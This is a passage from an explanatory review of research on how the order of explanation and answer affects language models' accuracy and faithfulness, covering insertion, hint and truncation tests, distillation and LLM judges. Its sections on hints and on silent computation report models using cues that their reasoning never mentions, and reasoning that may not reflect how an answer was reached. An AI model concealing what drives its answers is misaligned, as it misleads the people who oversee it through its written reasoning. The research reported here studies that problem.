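They argue that if explanations reflect how the model reasons, the order should have little effect on the answer. Large differences would then indicate that the explanations aren't causally tied to the model's decisions.

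This makes sense if the model's answer is fixed before it writes anything and its explanation accurately describes how it reached that answer. But an explanation that helps determine the answer may well change it, and should when the answer would otherwise be wrong. A model whose explanations never influenced its answers could get a perfect consistency score. The order can also change the answer even when the underlying probabilities stay the same, as in the earlier example with labels A and B.

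In Liang and colleagues' own results, untuned Qwen gave the same label in both orders for only 58.1% of contradictions, and its labels were much better when it explained first. The disagreement counts against the explanations in the consistency score, even though explaining may have helped. When LLaVA had to choose an image for the second caption, it almost always chose the first image, whatever it had written, so its consistency was 98.7% and its accuracy was 0.8%.

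One A-OKVQA question is about what the orange vehicles at an airport are for, and the correct answer is "air traffic". Untuned Qwen answered "shuttle" in both orders, even after explaining that the vehicles were not "shuttles for passengers". LLaVA chose "air traffic" when it answered first. When it explained first, it described the vehicles as likely shuttles or trucks and then chose "shuttle". Only Qwen's result counts as evidence of faithfulness, because its answer was the same in both orders, even though LLaVA's answer followed from its explanation and Qwen's didn't.

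Direct evidence also shows that an explanation can guide these models. When Liang and colleagues gave them the human explanations for A-OKVQA, both models got nearly every answer right. Some of those explanations may have given the answer away, but the models clearly used the text.

Tuning raised consistency on contradictions to 93.5% for Qwen and 92.4% for LLaVA. Liang and colleagues see this as better alignment between explanations and predictions. But the training loss rewards the same answer and the same explanation in both orders:

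Loss = −(average log P(explanation, answer | input) + average log P(answer, explanation | input))

The two terms represent the two orders, so the models were trained to agree with themselves across orders. More accurate models also agree with themselves more often. If a model is right 90% of the time in each order, it must give the same answer on at least 80% of the items, even if it ignores its explanations.

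When Qwen answers first and then explains, low consistency is still a reason not to assume that the explanation describes the reasoning Qwen would have produced before answering. That reasoning might have led to a different label.

A more direct check would keep the input fixed and swap the explanation, as in the test with invented words. VQA-X includes suitable pairs of similar photos for which the same question has different answers. In one pair, the question is "Is the water calm?", and one photo shows waves and foam while the other shows still water. A researcher could give the model the photo of still water with the explanation from the other photo. If the model answered "no", it would be following the text over the picture. If it answered "yes", it might have ignored the text, or it might have checked the text against the photo and rejected it. Blurring the water would help because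 it would prevent that check.

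## Does the order change the answers of large language models?

Camburu and colleagues had to train separate networks to compare the two orders. With a large language model, a researcher can switch the order by changing a line in the prompt. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025), for example, treats "predict-then-explain" and "explain-then-predict" as two settings for the same model and traces both to *e-SNLI*.

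A large language model writes its reply one token at a time, and each token can depend only on the text before it, so an explanation can influence the label only if it comes first.

A request for an explanation can change the label in either order, because the request and any explanations in the prompt's examples come before the whole reply. A predict-first prompt is therefore not equivalent to a prompt that asks only for a label. In *Lost in Interpretation* (2026), models selected evidence from a text and wrote an explanation in a language that the prompt specified. Swapping the order of the evidence and the explanation left most of the selected evidence unchanged, with an average overlap of 0.87, where 1 means identical selections. The paper attributes this to the language instruction, which affects everything after it in either order.

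### Arithmetic

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. A model asked for only the answer wrote 27. When the examples in its prompt included worked steps, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9. Such prompts more than doubled the accuracy of the largest GPT and PaLM models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems.

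Wei and colleagues point out that explanations in earlier work usually came after the answer, citing Narang and colleagues and Lampinen and colleagues (2022). They therefore tested whether reasoning would also help when it came after the answer, as it might if its main effect was to bring up relevant knowledge from the model's training. Two models, with 137 and 540 billion parameters, did about as well with the reasoning after the answer as with no reasoning.

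Wei and colleagues also had the models write a row of dots, as long as the equation needed to solve the problem, before the answer. This didn't help either, so producing more tokens doesn't by itself explain the benefit of reasoning first. In the apple problem, a model that answers first has to do both steps before it writes anything, while a model that reasons first can write down the 3 and use it in the second step. On problems with only one step, reasoning first made little difference or slightly lowered accuracy.

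A more recent experiment shows how much this depends on the task. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o-mini, two Llama models and a Mistral model on six tasks. The table shows the models' average accuracy without examples in the prompt.

| Task | Answer only | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| Word problems (GSM8K) | 24.6% | 80.9% |
| Working out true/false expressions | 51.6% | 80.6% |
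| Finding the sarcastic sentence | 56.6% | 75.2% |
| Judging what caused an event | 58.7% | 64.8% |
| Commonsense questions (ECQA) | 76.0% | 75.6% |
| Natural language inference (e-SNLI) | 59.3% | 59.1% |

Reasoning helped most on the two tasks that require several steps of calculation. It didn't improve accuracy on commonsense questions or natural language inference, the tasks on which Rajani and colleagues and Camburu and colleagues built their explain-first systems. But it did raise accuracy by almost 19 points on spotting sarcasm, which takes judgement rather than calculation.

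Dhaini and colleagues mainly studied whose explanations work best in a prompt's examples, so they varied the source of the explanations and not the order of label and explanation. On the sarcasm task, six examples with explanations by the model o3-mini gave 81.4% accuracy, compared with 58.7% for six examples without explanations. On e-SNLI, o3-mini's explanations lowered accuracy from 72.4% to 60.8%, while human ones left it almost unchanged at 72.6%. A bad choice of explanations can therefore lower accuracy by more than most of the differences between orders described below.

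### Classifying documents

In *Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning*, Elbakian and Carton (2025) compared both orders directly on tasks that require a judgement about a document, such as checking scientific claims and detecting personal attacks in Wikipedia comments. The "explanations" were passages that the model quoted from the document, not free text. The model was prompted with two examples of each possible label and had to reply with a label field and an explanation field, in one order or the other.

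| Dataset | GPT-4, explain-first | GPT-4, predict-first | Gemini 1.5, explain-first | Gemini 1.5, predict-first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRC (reading comprehension) | 86.1% | 89.7% | 87.4% | 88.5% |
| SciFact (scientific claims) | 83.3% | 87.0% | 84.1% | 83.7% |
| WikiAttack (personal attacks) | 74.3% | 79.0% | 69.0% | 72.8% |
| Evidence Inference (medical treatments) | 88.8% | 87.0% | 83.1% | 83.9% |
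| HealthFC (health claims) | 78.3% | 83.5% | 81.9% | 80.9% |

GPT-4 scored 4 to 5 points higher on four of the five datasets when it predicted before explaining. Elbakian and Carton report significant differences for GPT-4 on MultiRC, SciFact and HealthFC, and none for Gemini. They conclude that the order doesn't matter, which fits Gemini's results better than GPT-4's.

GPT-4 did better explaining first on only one dataset, and that result is the least reliable. The version of GPT-4 used there failed to quote the document exactly in 40% of its explain-first replies. The reported accuracy of 88.8% excludes those replies, so it represents 159 correct labels out of 179, from a sample of 300 items. If the failures were more common on hard documents, the remaining items would be easier than the full set.

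GPT-4 also scored between 0.4 and 10.2 points higher when it predicted first and then quoted evidence than when it gave only a label. It produced the quotes after the labels, so the quotes could not have influenced them. But the request for quotes could have helped, and so could the quotes in the prompt's examples, which show what kind of passage matters for each label.

Model size may also determine whether reasoning first helps with judgements. In *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding*, Shi, Bian and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen1.5 models on Chinese tasks such as identifying a text's topic or its author's stance. Compared with giving only a label, reasoning first made almost no difference to a model with 0.5 billion parameters, but raised accuracy by 1.2 points with 7 billion and 1.8 points with 32 billion. But on reading questions that also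 required common sense, reasoning first lowered the 32-billion-parameter model's score from 84.2% to 80.9%.

To find out why reasoning can hurt, Shi and colleagues examined 400 cases in which a 7-billion-parameter model they had trained on both labels and explanations was wrong after reasoning but right without it. Most of the errors came from misunderstanding part of the text, not from faulty logic. The model tended to reason through the whole text, although a few words often determined the label. Each extra passage gave it another chance to misread something and carry the mistake into its answer.

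### Asking for a justification afterwards

If asking for an explanation can by itself improve a label, a developer could stop the model before it writes the explanation. In *Post-Reasoning*, Sin, Bhardwaj and Poria (2026) tested this idea on 13 models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini. They told each model to state its final answer immediately and then justify it. This instruction beat asking for the answer alone in 99 of 117 combinations of model and benchmark, with an average relative improvement of 15.57%.

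Relative improvements exaggerate the effect when scores are low. Llama 3.1 8B doubled its accuracy on one set of competition problems, but only from 1.44% to 2.88%. On GSM8K, Llama 3.3 70B rose from 34.3% to 35.8%, and four of the ten open models got slightly worse. The four models that Dhaini and colleagues tested, including Llama 3.3 70B, averaged 80.9% on GSM8K when they reasoned first. Asking a model to explain its answer afterwards is no substitute for having it work through the calculation first, which agrees with what Wei and colleagues found in 2022.

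Sin and colleagues' main experiments have no explain-first condition, so they can't show which order is better, but they do show that the baseline matters. An explain-first prompt that does better than asking for the answer alone might not do better than asking for the answer followed by a justification.

### Choices without a correct answer

Accuracy can also hide changes in individual answers, because a switch from wrong to right cancels one from right to wrong. Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?*, measured these changes directly. They asked models to answer a survey about affordable housing as an American with a given political party and housing situation, such as a Republican who rents. The questions covered support for a development two miles from home and one an eighth of a mile away.

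Each of three models answered in three formats: a choice alone, a choice followed by a brief explanation, and a brief explanation followed by a choice. The table shows how often a model's choice matched the one it made without an explanation. A match doesn't mean that the answer was correct or agreed with what people said. Each percentage covers 360 answers.

| Model | Choice, then explanation | Explanation, then choice |
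|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 96.4% | 79.4% |
| Phi-4 14B | 79.4% | 70.3% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 98.6% | 64.7% |

Explaining first reduced agreement for every model. Some disagreement comes from chance, because Cai and colleagues sampled the answers at random and ran each format separately. They didn't measure how often two choice-only runs would agree. But chance can hardly account for Gemma's 34-point drop, since its choices almost always matched when the explanation came second.

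Gemma's answers also became less supportive of housing, by an average of 0.36 points on a four-point scale. For comparison, moving the development from two miles to an eighth of a mile away lowered support among the 843 people in the original survey by 0.47 points. Phi-4's average barely changed because 15.3% of its answers became less supportive and 14.4% became more supportive, so the average alone doesn't show that the order had an effect.

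The explanations mentioned distance more often when they came before the choice, by 32 percentage points for Qwen, 34 for Phi-4 and 14 for Gemma. The order may have changed the choices because writing about how close the development is made the models give distance more weight, but the experiment didn't test this. It also doesn't show which order is better for simulating people, because the agreement rates don't involve the human answers.

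### Training small models in both orders

Developers often use distillation, training a small "student" model on explanations written by a larger "teacher". The explanation can go before or after the label in the training text. Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2024), in *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation*, compared the two orders by training three students with at most about two billion parameters on explanations from Mistral-7B. Shi and colleagues made the same comparison with Qwen1.5.

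| Task and student | Label only | Explanation before label | Explanation after label |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA, average of three students | 66.5% | 69.5% | 72.0% |
| OpenBookQA, average of three students | 58.4% | 66.4% | 70.6% |
| QuaRel, average of three students | 69.8% | 73.7% | 76.9% |
| Chinese tasks, Qwen 0.5B | 73.4% | 61.3% | 68.1% |
| Chinese tasks, Qwen 7B | 88.5% | 80.0% | 84.4% |
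| Chinese tasks, Qwen 32B | 91.4% | 87.0% | 89.9% |

OpenBookQA contains elementary science questions, and QuaRel contains questions about physical comparisons, such as which surface causes more friction. The first three rows are from Wadhwa and colleagues, and the others are from Shi and colleagues.

Putting the explanation after the label worked better in every row, and in all nine comparisons behind the first three rows. The reason is probably exposure bias, as in Jang and Lukasiewicz's T5 systems. A student that explains first has to base its label on its own explanation, which is worse than the teacher's. *Efficient Reasoning Distillation* (2026) reports the same pattern for a small video-language model, which improved with explanations after the answer and got worse with explanations before it.

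The two experiments disagree about whether explanations help at all. Shi and colleagues suggest that long explanations crowd out the label. Training normally averages the loss over all tokens, so a one-word label counts for very little beside a hundred-word explanation. They tried averaging the two losses separately and then adding them:

Loss = average loss on label tokens + average loss on explanation tokens

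This resembles the weighting that Camburu and colleagues used in 2018. The students learned to produce the label and the explanation as separate outputs, so neither came first. At test time they produced only the label, and they beat students trained only on labels at every size, by 3.6 points for the smallest model and by 0.3 to 0.4 for the two larger ones in the table.

Wadhwa and colleagues also shuffled the words of each explanation. GPT-2 still scored 69.6% on CommonsenseQA with shuffled explanations after the label, compared with 70.9% for intact ones. When the shuffled explanations came before the label, its accuracy fell from 67.2% to 34.6%, presumably because it had to write a jumble of words and then answer based on it. Keeping only the 15 words that most influenced the label worked about as well as keeping the full explanation, but 15 words with meanings similar to the label's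 added almost nothing. The student models apparently learned which ideas connect a question to its answer without learning an argument.

Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026), in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, trained a 400-million-parameter model to decide whether a user's request is safe. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Training the model to write a reason after its verdict raised accuracy from 78.7% to 82.7%. Replacing the reason with a fixed sentence of the same length gave 78.2%, so longer training text didn't help by itself. Using reasons written for other requests with the same label gave 81.1%, or 60% of the gain, and the rest came from matching the reason to the request.

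Part of the four-point gain may come from a poorly tuned baseline, because the verdict-only model improved by 1.7 points when Alderete and colleagues halved its learning rate. They explain why predict-first training helps, but they can't compare the two orders because they never trained a model to give its reason first.

Explaining first made medical risk scores considerably less accurate. *Rethinking Synthetic Rationale Supervision for Disease Prediction* (2026) trained models to estimate a patient's risk of dementia and measured how often they ranked a patient with the disease above one without it. Models trained on labels alone averaged 0.734, where random guessing would give 0.5. Models trained to write an explanation first averaged 0.604, or 0.592 when the explanation was step by step.

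These comparisons give a developer good reason to train a small classifier to predict before explaining. None of them includes arithmetic, so they don't give good reason to train a small model to answer word problems before working them out.

### Models that reason before they reply

GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 and the other models in the direct comparisons of prompts began their replies without a separate reasoning step. Many newer models, like most of those that Mayne and colleagues tested, reason before they reply, often out of the user's sight, so they aren't predict-first even when the reply starts with the answer.

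The order of the visible reply should then matter much less for arithmetic, because the model could calculate before replying. The effect on judgements is harder to predict. A model that has already chosen an answer to the housing survey might keep it regardless of the format, or writing about distance might still change its choice.

Little of the existing evidence covers models that reason before they answer. Sin and colleagues switched off this reasoning where they could in their main tests, but report that asking for a justification after the answer also helped open models that reasoned first. The dementia experiment included Qwen3-8B, a model built for reasoning, and training it to explain first still lowered its performance. However, it was fine-tuned on someone else's explanations, which may interfere with how it normally reasons.

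A useful comparison would test one model with its reasoning switched on and off, asking it in each mode to explain before answering and to explain after, on both word problems and judgements. It would repeat each prompt several times, to separate the effect of the order from the normal variation in the model's answers to the same prompt. This would show whether reasoning beforehand shrinks the gap between the orders, but not whether any remaining gap comes from the visible explanation or from the instruction, which can also change the hidden reasoning.

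To separate those two causes, the researcher could save the reasoning from one run and have the model continue from it twice, once with the explanation first and once with the answer first. If the saved reasoning for the apple problem ends with 9 and the model answers 9 in both orders, the visible explanation has had no effect on the answer. If the model's housing choices still differ between the two orders, they weren't fully determined before the reply began.

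## Are explanations more faithful when a language model writes them before its answer?

When a model explains its view of a housing development before choosing an answer, the explanation can influence the choice but still leave out another factor that affected it.

In *The Probabilities Also Matter*, Siegel, Camburu and colleagues (2024) distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation has explanatory faithfulness if it reflects how the model reached its answer, and causal faithfulness if the answer also depends on the explanation's text. Researchers usually test the first by editing the input and the second by editing the explanation.

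| Test | What the researcher does | Sign of unfaithfulness | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion | Adds a word to the input | The answer changes, but the explanation doesn't mention the word | Either |
| Hint | Adds a clue that points to one answer | The answer follows the clue, but the explanation doesn't mention it | Either |
| Truncation | Cuts the reasoning short and asks for an answer | The answer stays the same | Explain-first only |
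| Corruption | Puts a mistake into the reasoning | The answer stays the same | Explain-first only |

Researchers can't use truncation and corruption tests to compare the two orders, because in a predict-first reply the model gives its answer before the explanation begins. They can score both orders only with the insertion and hint tests.

### One inserted word

Atanasova and colleagues introduced the insertion test in 2023 for trained T5 systems. Siegel and colleagues applied it to three Llama 2 models, each prompted with 20 examples that included human explanations. One e-SNLI item shows how it works:

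1. The premise is "Three people are riding a carriage pulled by four horses", and the hypothesis is "The horses are scrawny." The largest model's explanation is "The horses could be scrawny or not", which supports "neutral".
2. The researchers insert "joyous" before "horses" in the premise and run the model again.
3. They compare the probabilities of the three labels before and after the insertion, and find a large shift.
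4. They search the new explanation for the inserted word. It reads, "The horses are joyous, so they are not scrawny."

The model passes on this item because its explanation contains "joyous". The argument is bad, since a horse can be both joyous and scrawny, but a faithful explanation should give the model's reason even when that reason is bad. The model would have failed if the new explanation had been "Horses that pull carriages are strong".

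The original test counts only the cases in which the label changes. Siegel and colleagues point out that a model could get a perfect score by repeating the whole input as its explanation, since the inserted word would always be in it. Suppose that researchers make 100 insertions and 20 of them change the label:

| Model | Mentions the word when the label changed | Mentions the word when it did not | Original score | Correlation |
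|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16 of 20 | 64 of 80 | 80% | 0 |
| B | 12 of 20 | 8 of 80 | 60% | 0.5 |

Model A has the better original score, but it mentions 80% of the inserted words whether or not they changed the label, so a mention doesn't indicate that a word mattered. Model B misses more of the words that mattered, but the words it does mention are much more likely to have changed the label.

Siegel and colleagues' own score is a correlation of this kind, with one refinement. A shift from 49% to 51% can change the label although little has happened, while a shift from 1% to 49% may leave it unchanged. They therefore measure how much probability moves between labels, a quantity called the total variation distance:

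Distance = ½ × sum over labels of |probability before − probability after|

For example, if "neutral" falls from 80% to 10% and "contradiction" rises from 10% to 80%, the distance is ½ × (0.7 + 0.7) = 0.7. These probabilities are invented, but the distance is the same as in the joyous horses example. The faithfulness score is the correlation between this distance and whether the explanation mentions the word. It is 0 when mentions carry no information about the distance, and positive when explanations tend to mention words that affect the prediction more.

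### The score for each order

Siegel and colleagues ran both orders on e-SNLI and on two commonsense tasks, ECQA and ComVE. The table gives the correlations.

| Model | e-SNLI, predict-first | e-SNLI, explain-first | ECQA, predict-first | ECQA, explain-first | ComVE, predict-first | ComVE, explain-first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.245 | 0.141 | 0.047 | 0.065 | 0.040 | 0.125 |
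| Llama 2 13B | 0.227 | 0.189 | 0.055 | 0.036 | 0.036 | 0.201 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.411 | 0.304 | 0.083 | 0.038 | 0.172 | 0.238 |

All three models' explanations scored as more faithful on e-SNLI when the model predicted first, and on ComVE when it explained first. On ECQA, every correlation was close to zero. So neither order was generally more faithful on this test, and the task mattered more than the order.

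The e-SNLI gap may partly reflect how well the models did the task. The 70-billion-parameter model got 85.5% of the e-SNLI labels right when it predicted first and 74.9% when it explained first. On ComVE, where explaining first had the higher score, the model's accuracy was almost the same in both orders (97.7% and 98.5%).

The test also isn't quite the same for the two orders. When the model explains first, its label probabilities depend on the explanation it has just written, so mentioning "joyous" can itself shift them, which raises the correlation. This can't happen when the model predicts first. An explain-first model also tends to be very confident by the time it reaches the label, so an insertion often has either almost no effect or a very large one.

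The original test is misleading on ECQA. By that test, the 70-billion-parameter model's explanations were most faithful on ECQA, with a failure rate of 24.1% when it predicted first, compared with 29.3% on e-SNLI and 70.0% on ComVE. But ECQA's human explanations give reasons against every wrong option as well as for the right one, and the model imitated them. Its explanations repeated so much of the question that they usually included the inserted word, whether or not that word had affected the model's answer.

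### Larger models and longer explanations

In their 2025 paper, Siegel and colleagues extended the test to 62 models from eight families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Half were pretrained models, which only continue text and so imitated the human explanations in the prompt. The other half were versions of the same models trained to follow instructions. The team made 20,000 insertions per dataset.

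They also simplified the score. It now correlates whether the explanation mentions the inserted text with whether the label changed, as in the example with models A and B, so it also works for models that don't reveal their probabilities. The simplified score accounted for 92% of the variation in the earlier correlation, while the original insertion test accounted for 6%.

Larger models had more faithful explanations by this measure. In the Qwen 2.5 family, they mentioned more of the words that had changed the label and fewer of those that hadn't. This trend isn't evidence for either order, because the curves that show it are for predict-first prompts and each model's overall score averages the two orders.

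Training models to follow instructions had no consistent effect. The instruction-trained models scored higher on ECQA, while the pretrained models scored higher on e-SNLI. Much of the difference came from the length of their explanations. The pretrained models copied the length of the human explanations, which are short on e-SNLI and ComVE and long on ECQA. Their explanations mentioned fewer inserted words of both kinds when they were shorter and more when they were longer.

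Siegel and colleagues produced the same trade-off by asking for explanations that ranged from "very concise" to "very comprehensive". They recommend testing a model at several lengths. If each mention of a word counts as a guess that the word changed the label, plotting correct guesses against false alarms across those lengths gives a curve. The area under it is 0.5 if the mentions carry no information and 1 if the guesses are perfect.

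Explanation length can also affect a comparison of the two orders. Step-by-step reasoning before an answer is often much longer than a justification after it, so it has more chances to include an inserted word. It could look more faithful on the original test for that reason alone.

Searching an explanation for a word also misses synonyms, and it counts "joyous" as mentioned even when the explanation says the horses' mood is irrelevant. The test can also penalize a good explanation when the input contains two sufficient reasons. If the premise already calls the horses fat, adding "burly" hardly changes the probability of "contradiction", so an explanation that mentions "burly" would count as a false alarm even if the model relied on both words.

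A larger problem is that a model could score well without describing its own reasoning. Siegel and colleagues suggest that if there is one natural way to solve a problem, a capable model will solve it that way and people will explain it that way. A model that has learned to imitate human explanations would then give a faithful one by coincidence. They propose testing models on tasks that can be solved in several ways, or tasks where the model has a reason to hide how it reached its answer.

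### Hints that the explanation leaves out

The hint test comes closer to this. A sensible explanation might well mention a word like "joyous", which is part of the scene in the question, but people wouldn't accept a hint as a reason. For example, a researcher could ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a note that a professor thinks the answer is B. If the model switches to B, the note probably caused the switch, and a faithful explanation should mention it. The researcher repeats this over many questions and counts how often the explanation mentions the note.

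Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, were among the first to apply this idea to chain of thought. They found that models often relied on such cues without mentioning them in their reasoning. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, extended the test to models trained to reason at length. According to Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, those models also rarely mentioned the cues, even when they had clearly influenced the answers.

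In both cases the reasoning came before the answer, so explaining first doesn't prevent this kind of omission. The professor's note is still in the model's input while it reasons, so the note can make the model favour arguments for B, and those arguments can then lead it to answer B. The answer would depend on the reasoning, as causal faithfulness requires, but a reader wouldn't learn that the note had determined which arguments appeared. Jacovi and Goldberg's film review has the same problem, because the word "Iran" determined which words the system highlighted.

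### Judges that change their reasons

Tapwal and colleagues studied a related problem in language models that judge other models' writing. Each judge received a document and two summaries, chose the better summary or declared a tie, and explained its verdict. In the main experiments, both summaries were paraphrases by the same model, so neither was really better.

The researchers then changed only the labels on the summaries. One label attributed a summary to a language model and the other to older summarizing software. In some runs they swapped the labels, and in others they removed them or replaced them with impressive but meaningless badges. A judge that relied only on the summaries would give the same verdict for the same reasons each time.

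The five judges, which had 7 to 9 billion parameters, changed their explanations a great deal even when their verdicts stayed the same. The reported drift was between 0.75 and 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1. But under the formula that Tapwal and colleagues give, two explanations with nothing in common would score 0.5, so an average near 0.8 is implausible for two paragraphs about the same summaries. The reported figures may instead be the share of explanations that changed by more than some threshold, which they also define.

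The evidence that judges rewrote their explanations to fit the labels is weaker. Each explanation scored 1 if its wording was closer to a description of the side the label favoured, and 0 if it was closer to the other side. Mistral-7B averaged about 0.43 and Llama 3.1 8B between 0.25 and 0.35, while the other three models were at or below about 0.10. All of these averages are below 0.5, so the explanations were more often closer to the other side, although Tapwal and colleagues interpret the two higher scores as alignment with the label. Only a comparison with explanations written without labels could show whether the labels had moved the wording towards the favoured side.

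Tapwal and colleagues also tried a procedure that puts the evidence first. The judge writes notes on accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, with supporting quotations. It then scores the summaries from those notes alone and gives its verdict last. The ordinary judge gives its verdict before its explanation, so this is partly a comparison of the two orders.

To test how firm the verdicts were, the researchers showed each judge swapped labels, recorded its verdict, then revealed the true labels. The ordinary judges changed their verdicts in 76% to 85% of cases, while the evidence-first judges did so in 5% to 22%.

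The evidence-first judges also declared a tie in 82% to 94% of comparisons without labels, whereas the ordinary judges almost never did. A tie is the right verdict on two equivalent summaries and leaves little to revise, but this probably doesn't account for the whole difference. A third procedure told the judge to consider the same four criteria but still put the verdict before the explanation in the output format. Those judges declared ties in roughly 71% to 84% of comparisons without labels, yet changed their verdicts in 76% to 82% of cases after the reveal.

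Writing down the evidence first therefore seems to have made the verdicts steadier. The explanations also changed less when the researchers padded one summary with redundant text, drifting by 0.08 to 0.11 compared with 0.14 to 0.18 for the ordinary judges. These improvements can't be attributed to the order alone, because the procedure also required quotations, scores and several separate steps. A steady explanation also isn't necessarily faithful, since a judge could give the same wrong reason every time.

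### Cutting the reasoning short

Truncation and corruption test whether a model's answer depends on the text it writes. In the cafeteria problem, the correct reasoning is 23 − 20 = 3, then 3 + 6 = 9. To truncate the reasoning, a researcher could stop the model after the first step and make it answer. If it answers 9, it didn't have to write the second step. To corrupt the reasoning, the researcher could change the first result to 4. A model that uses its text should then answer 10. If it still answers 9, it may have not used the text, or it may have corrected the mistake.

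Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, developed tests of this kind for language models. Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, applied truncation to newer open models that reason before they reply. After a model finished its reasoning, they cut the reasoning off after each sentence in turn. At each cut, they added the marker that ends the reasoning and the opening words of an answer, then recorded the model's answer. They also recorded its answer without any reasoning.

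The table shows how often the answer changed at least once between no reasoning and full reasoning. It leaves out changes that the model quickly reversed.

| Task | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-30B | GPT-OSS-20B, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | 33.0% | 26.9% | 36.4% |
| Mathematics with numeric answers | 76.5% | 62.5% | 85.4% |
| Writing a search query | 37.0% | 19.8% | 2.7% |
| Choosing a tool | 1.2% | 0.0% | 3.9% |

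Datta and colleagues emphasize that Qwen3-4B's answer changed for only 32% of items on average. The reasoning almost never changed the answer when the model was choosing a tool, but it usually did in mathematics. Mathematics also counts for less in the average, because they sampled only 500 items for it and 1,000 for each of the other tasks. If each task counted equally, the figures in the table would average about 37%.

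Cox and colleagues' probes showed a similar split between simple judgements and logical deduction.

Even when the answer did change, the models usually kept writing long after the last change. Qwen3-4B wrote an average of 760 more tokens. On three harder sets of questions, including *Humanity's Last Exam*, between 32% and 67% of the reasoning came after the last change. Datta and colleagues also trained a probe to detect when a model's current answer would match its final one. Stopping Qwen3-4B at that point saved about 500 tokens per question and lowered accuracy by less than two points.

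Some of the text a model writes after settling on an answer may be checking that answer rather than explaining a decision already made. A person who sees at a glance that the answer is 9 may still do the sum, and would change the answer if the sum came out differently. Truncating the reasoning can't detect this kind of checking, because a check that finds no mistake leaves the answer as it was, but corrupting the reasoning might detect it.

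Nor does a stable answer make the text false. A model can fail the truncation test and still have given its real reasons.

### When the decision comes before the reply

A reasoning model may reach its answer before it begins its visible reply, so an explanation at the start of that reply can still come after the decision. Researchers therefore have to choose which text to test. Cutting the visible explanation may leave the answer unchanged because the full reasoning is still in the model's context. Datta and colleagues avoid this by cutting the reasoning itself. In a hint test, the reasoning might mention the professor's note while the visible explanation leaves it out, a difference that users who see only the reply can't check. Researchers therefore need to score the two texts separately.

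Unlike older predict-first systems, a reasoning model has its own reasoning in its context when it writes the visible explanation. It can base the explanation on that reasoning, but the explanation may still describe it inaccurately.

That record can be incomplete. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), warns that oversight is weakening. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems in the institute's tests that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, without written working, up from about 6 minutes for earlier models. Arithmetic used to be the clearest case in which a model needed its written steps. If a model can now do much of it silently, the steps it writes before an answer may no longer be the ones that produced the answer. The steps could still be correct, and the model could still have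 followed them internally, but writing them first is weaker evidence that it did than it was for the models of 2022.

### One reasoning sequence for both outputs

Cahlik, Alves and Kordik (2025), in *Reasoning-Grounded Natural Language Explanations for Language Models*, propose a design in which neither output comes first. The model writes a reasoning sequence, then produces the answer and the explanation in two separate runs from that sequence. With *r* for the reasoning, the design amounts to:

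p(y, e | x, r) = p(y | x, r) × p(e | x, r)

Neither the answer *y* nor the explanation *e* can depend on the other, so if they agree, it should be because both follow from the reasoning.

Cahlik and colleagues tested this on five language models with about 7 to 14 billion parameters, which they trained to imitate simple classifiers whose rules they knew. One classifier was a decision tree for mortgage applications. For one applicant, the reasoning sequence is "1,0,0,0,1". The first four digits record comparisons, such as whether the loan is more than 79% of the property's value, and the last digit means the bank issues the mortgage. The explanation puts the comparisons into sentences and ends with the decision, while the answer gives only the decision.

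The table compares models trained on both outputs, with and without the reasoning sequence. Each range covers the five models.

| Task and measure | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract decision tree, answer correct | 45.0–52.0% | 71.5–87.5% |
| Abstract decision tree, explanation correct | 97.5–99.5% | 71.5–87.5% |
| Abstract decision tree, answer and explanation agree | 43.5–50.5% | 99.5–100% |
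| Mortgages, answer correct | 81.0–86.5% | 97.0–100% |
| Mortgages, explanation correct | 93.5–99.0% | 97.0–100% |
| Mortgages, answer and explanation agree | 82.0–87.5% | 100% |

An explanation counts as correct if it ends in the right class. Without the reasoning sequence, the models' answers on the abstract tree were no better than guesses, while their explanations were nearly always correct. The models worked through the tree step by step in the explanation but had to give the answer in a single step. A reader would therefore have seen a correct explanation of a decision process that the models hadn't followed to reach their answer.

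With the reasoning sequence, the two outputs almost always agreed, even when both were wrong. The explanations for the abstract tree became less accurate because they repeated mistakes from the reasoning. This makes them more faithful, since an explanation of a wrong answer should contain the mistake that led to it.

Agreement alone doesn't show that the answer depends on the steps in the reasoning. Cahlik and colleagues therefore also flipped digits at random in the reasoning of one model, Llama 3 8B, and almost all the changes carried over into its explanations and answers. But they flipped the final decision as well as the comparisons before it. The model could have copied its answer from the last digit and ignored the rest, in which case the explanation would list comparisons that played no part in the answer.

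Flipping only one of the earlier digits would separate these possibilities. If the answer changed to fit the altered comparison, the model would be using the steps. If it still matched the unchanged last digit, the decision would have come from whatever produced that digit when the model first wrote the sequence. Ordinary questions would be harder still, because nobody has a record of how a model should decide whether a hypothesis follows from a premise, whereas Cahlik and colleagues could train on the correct reasoning for each input.
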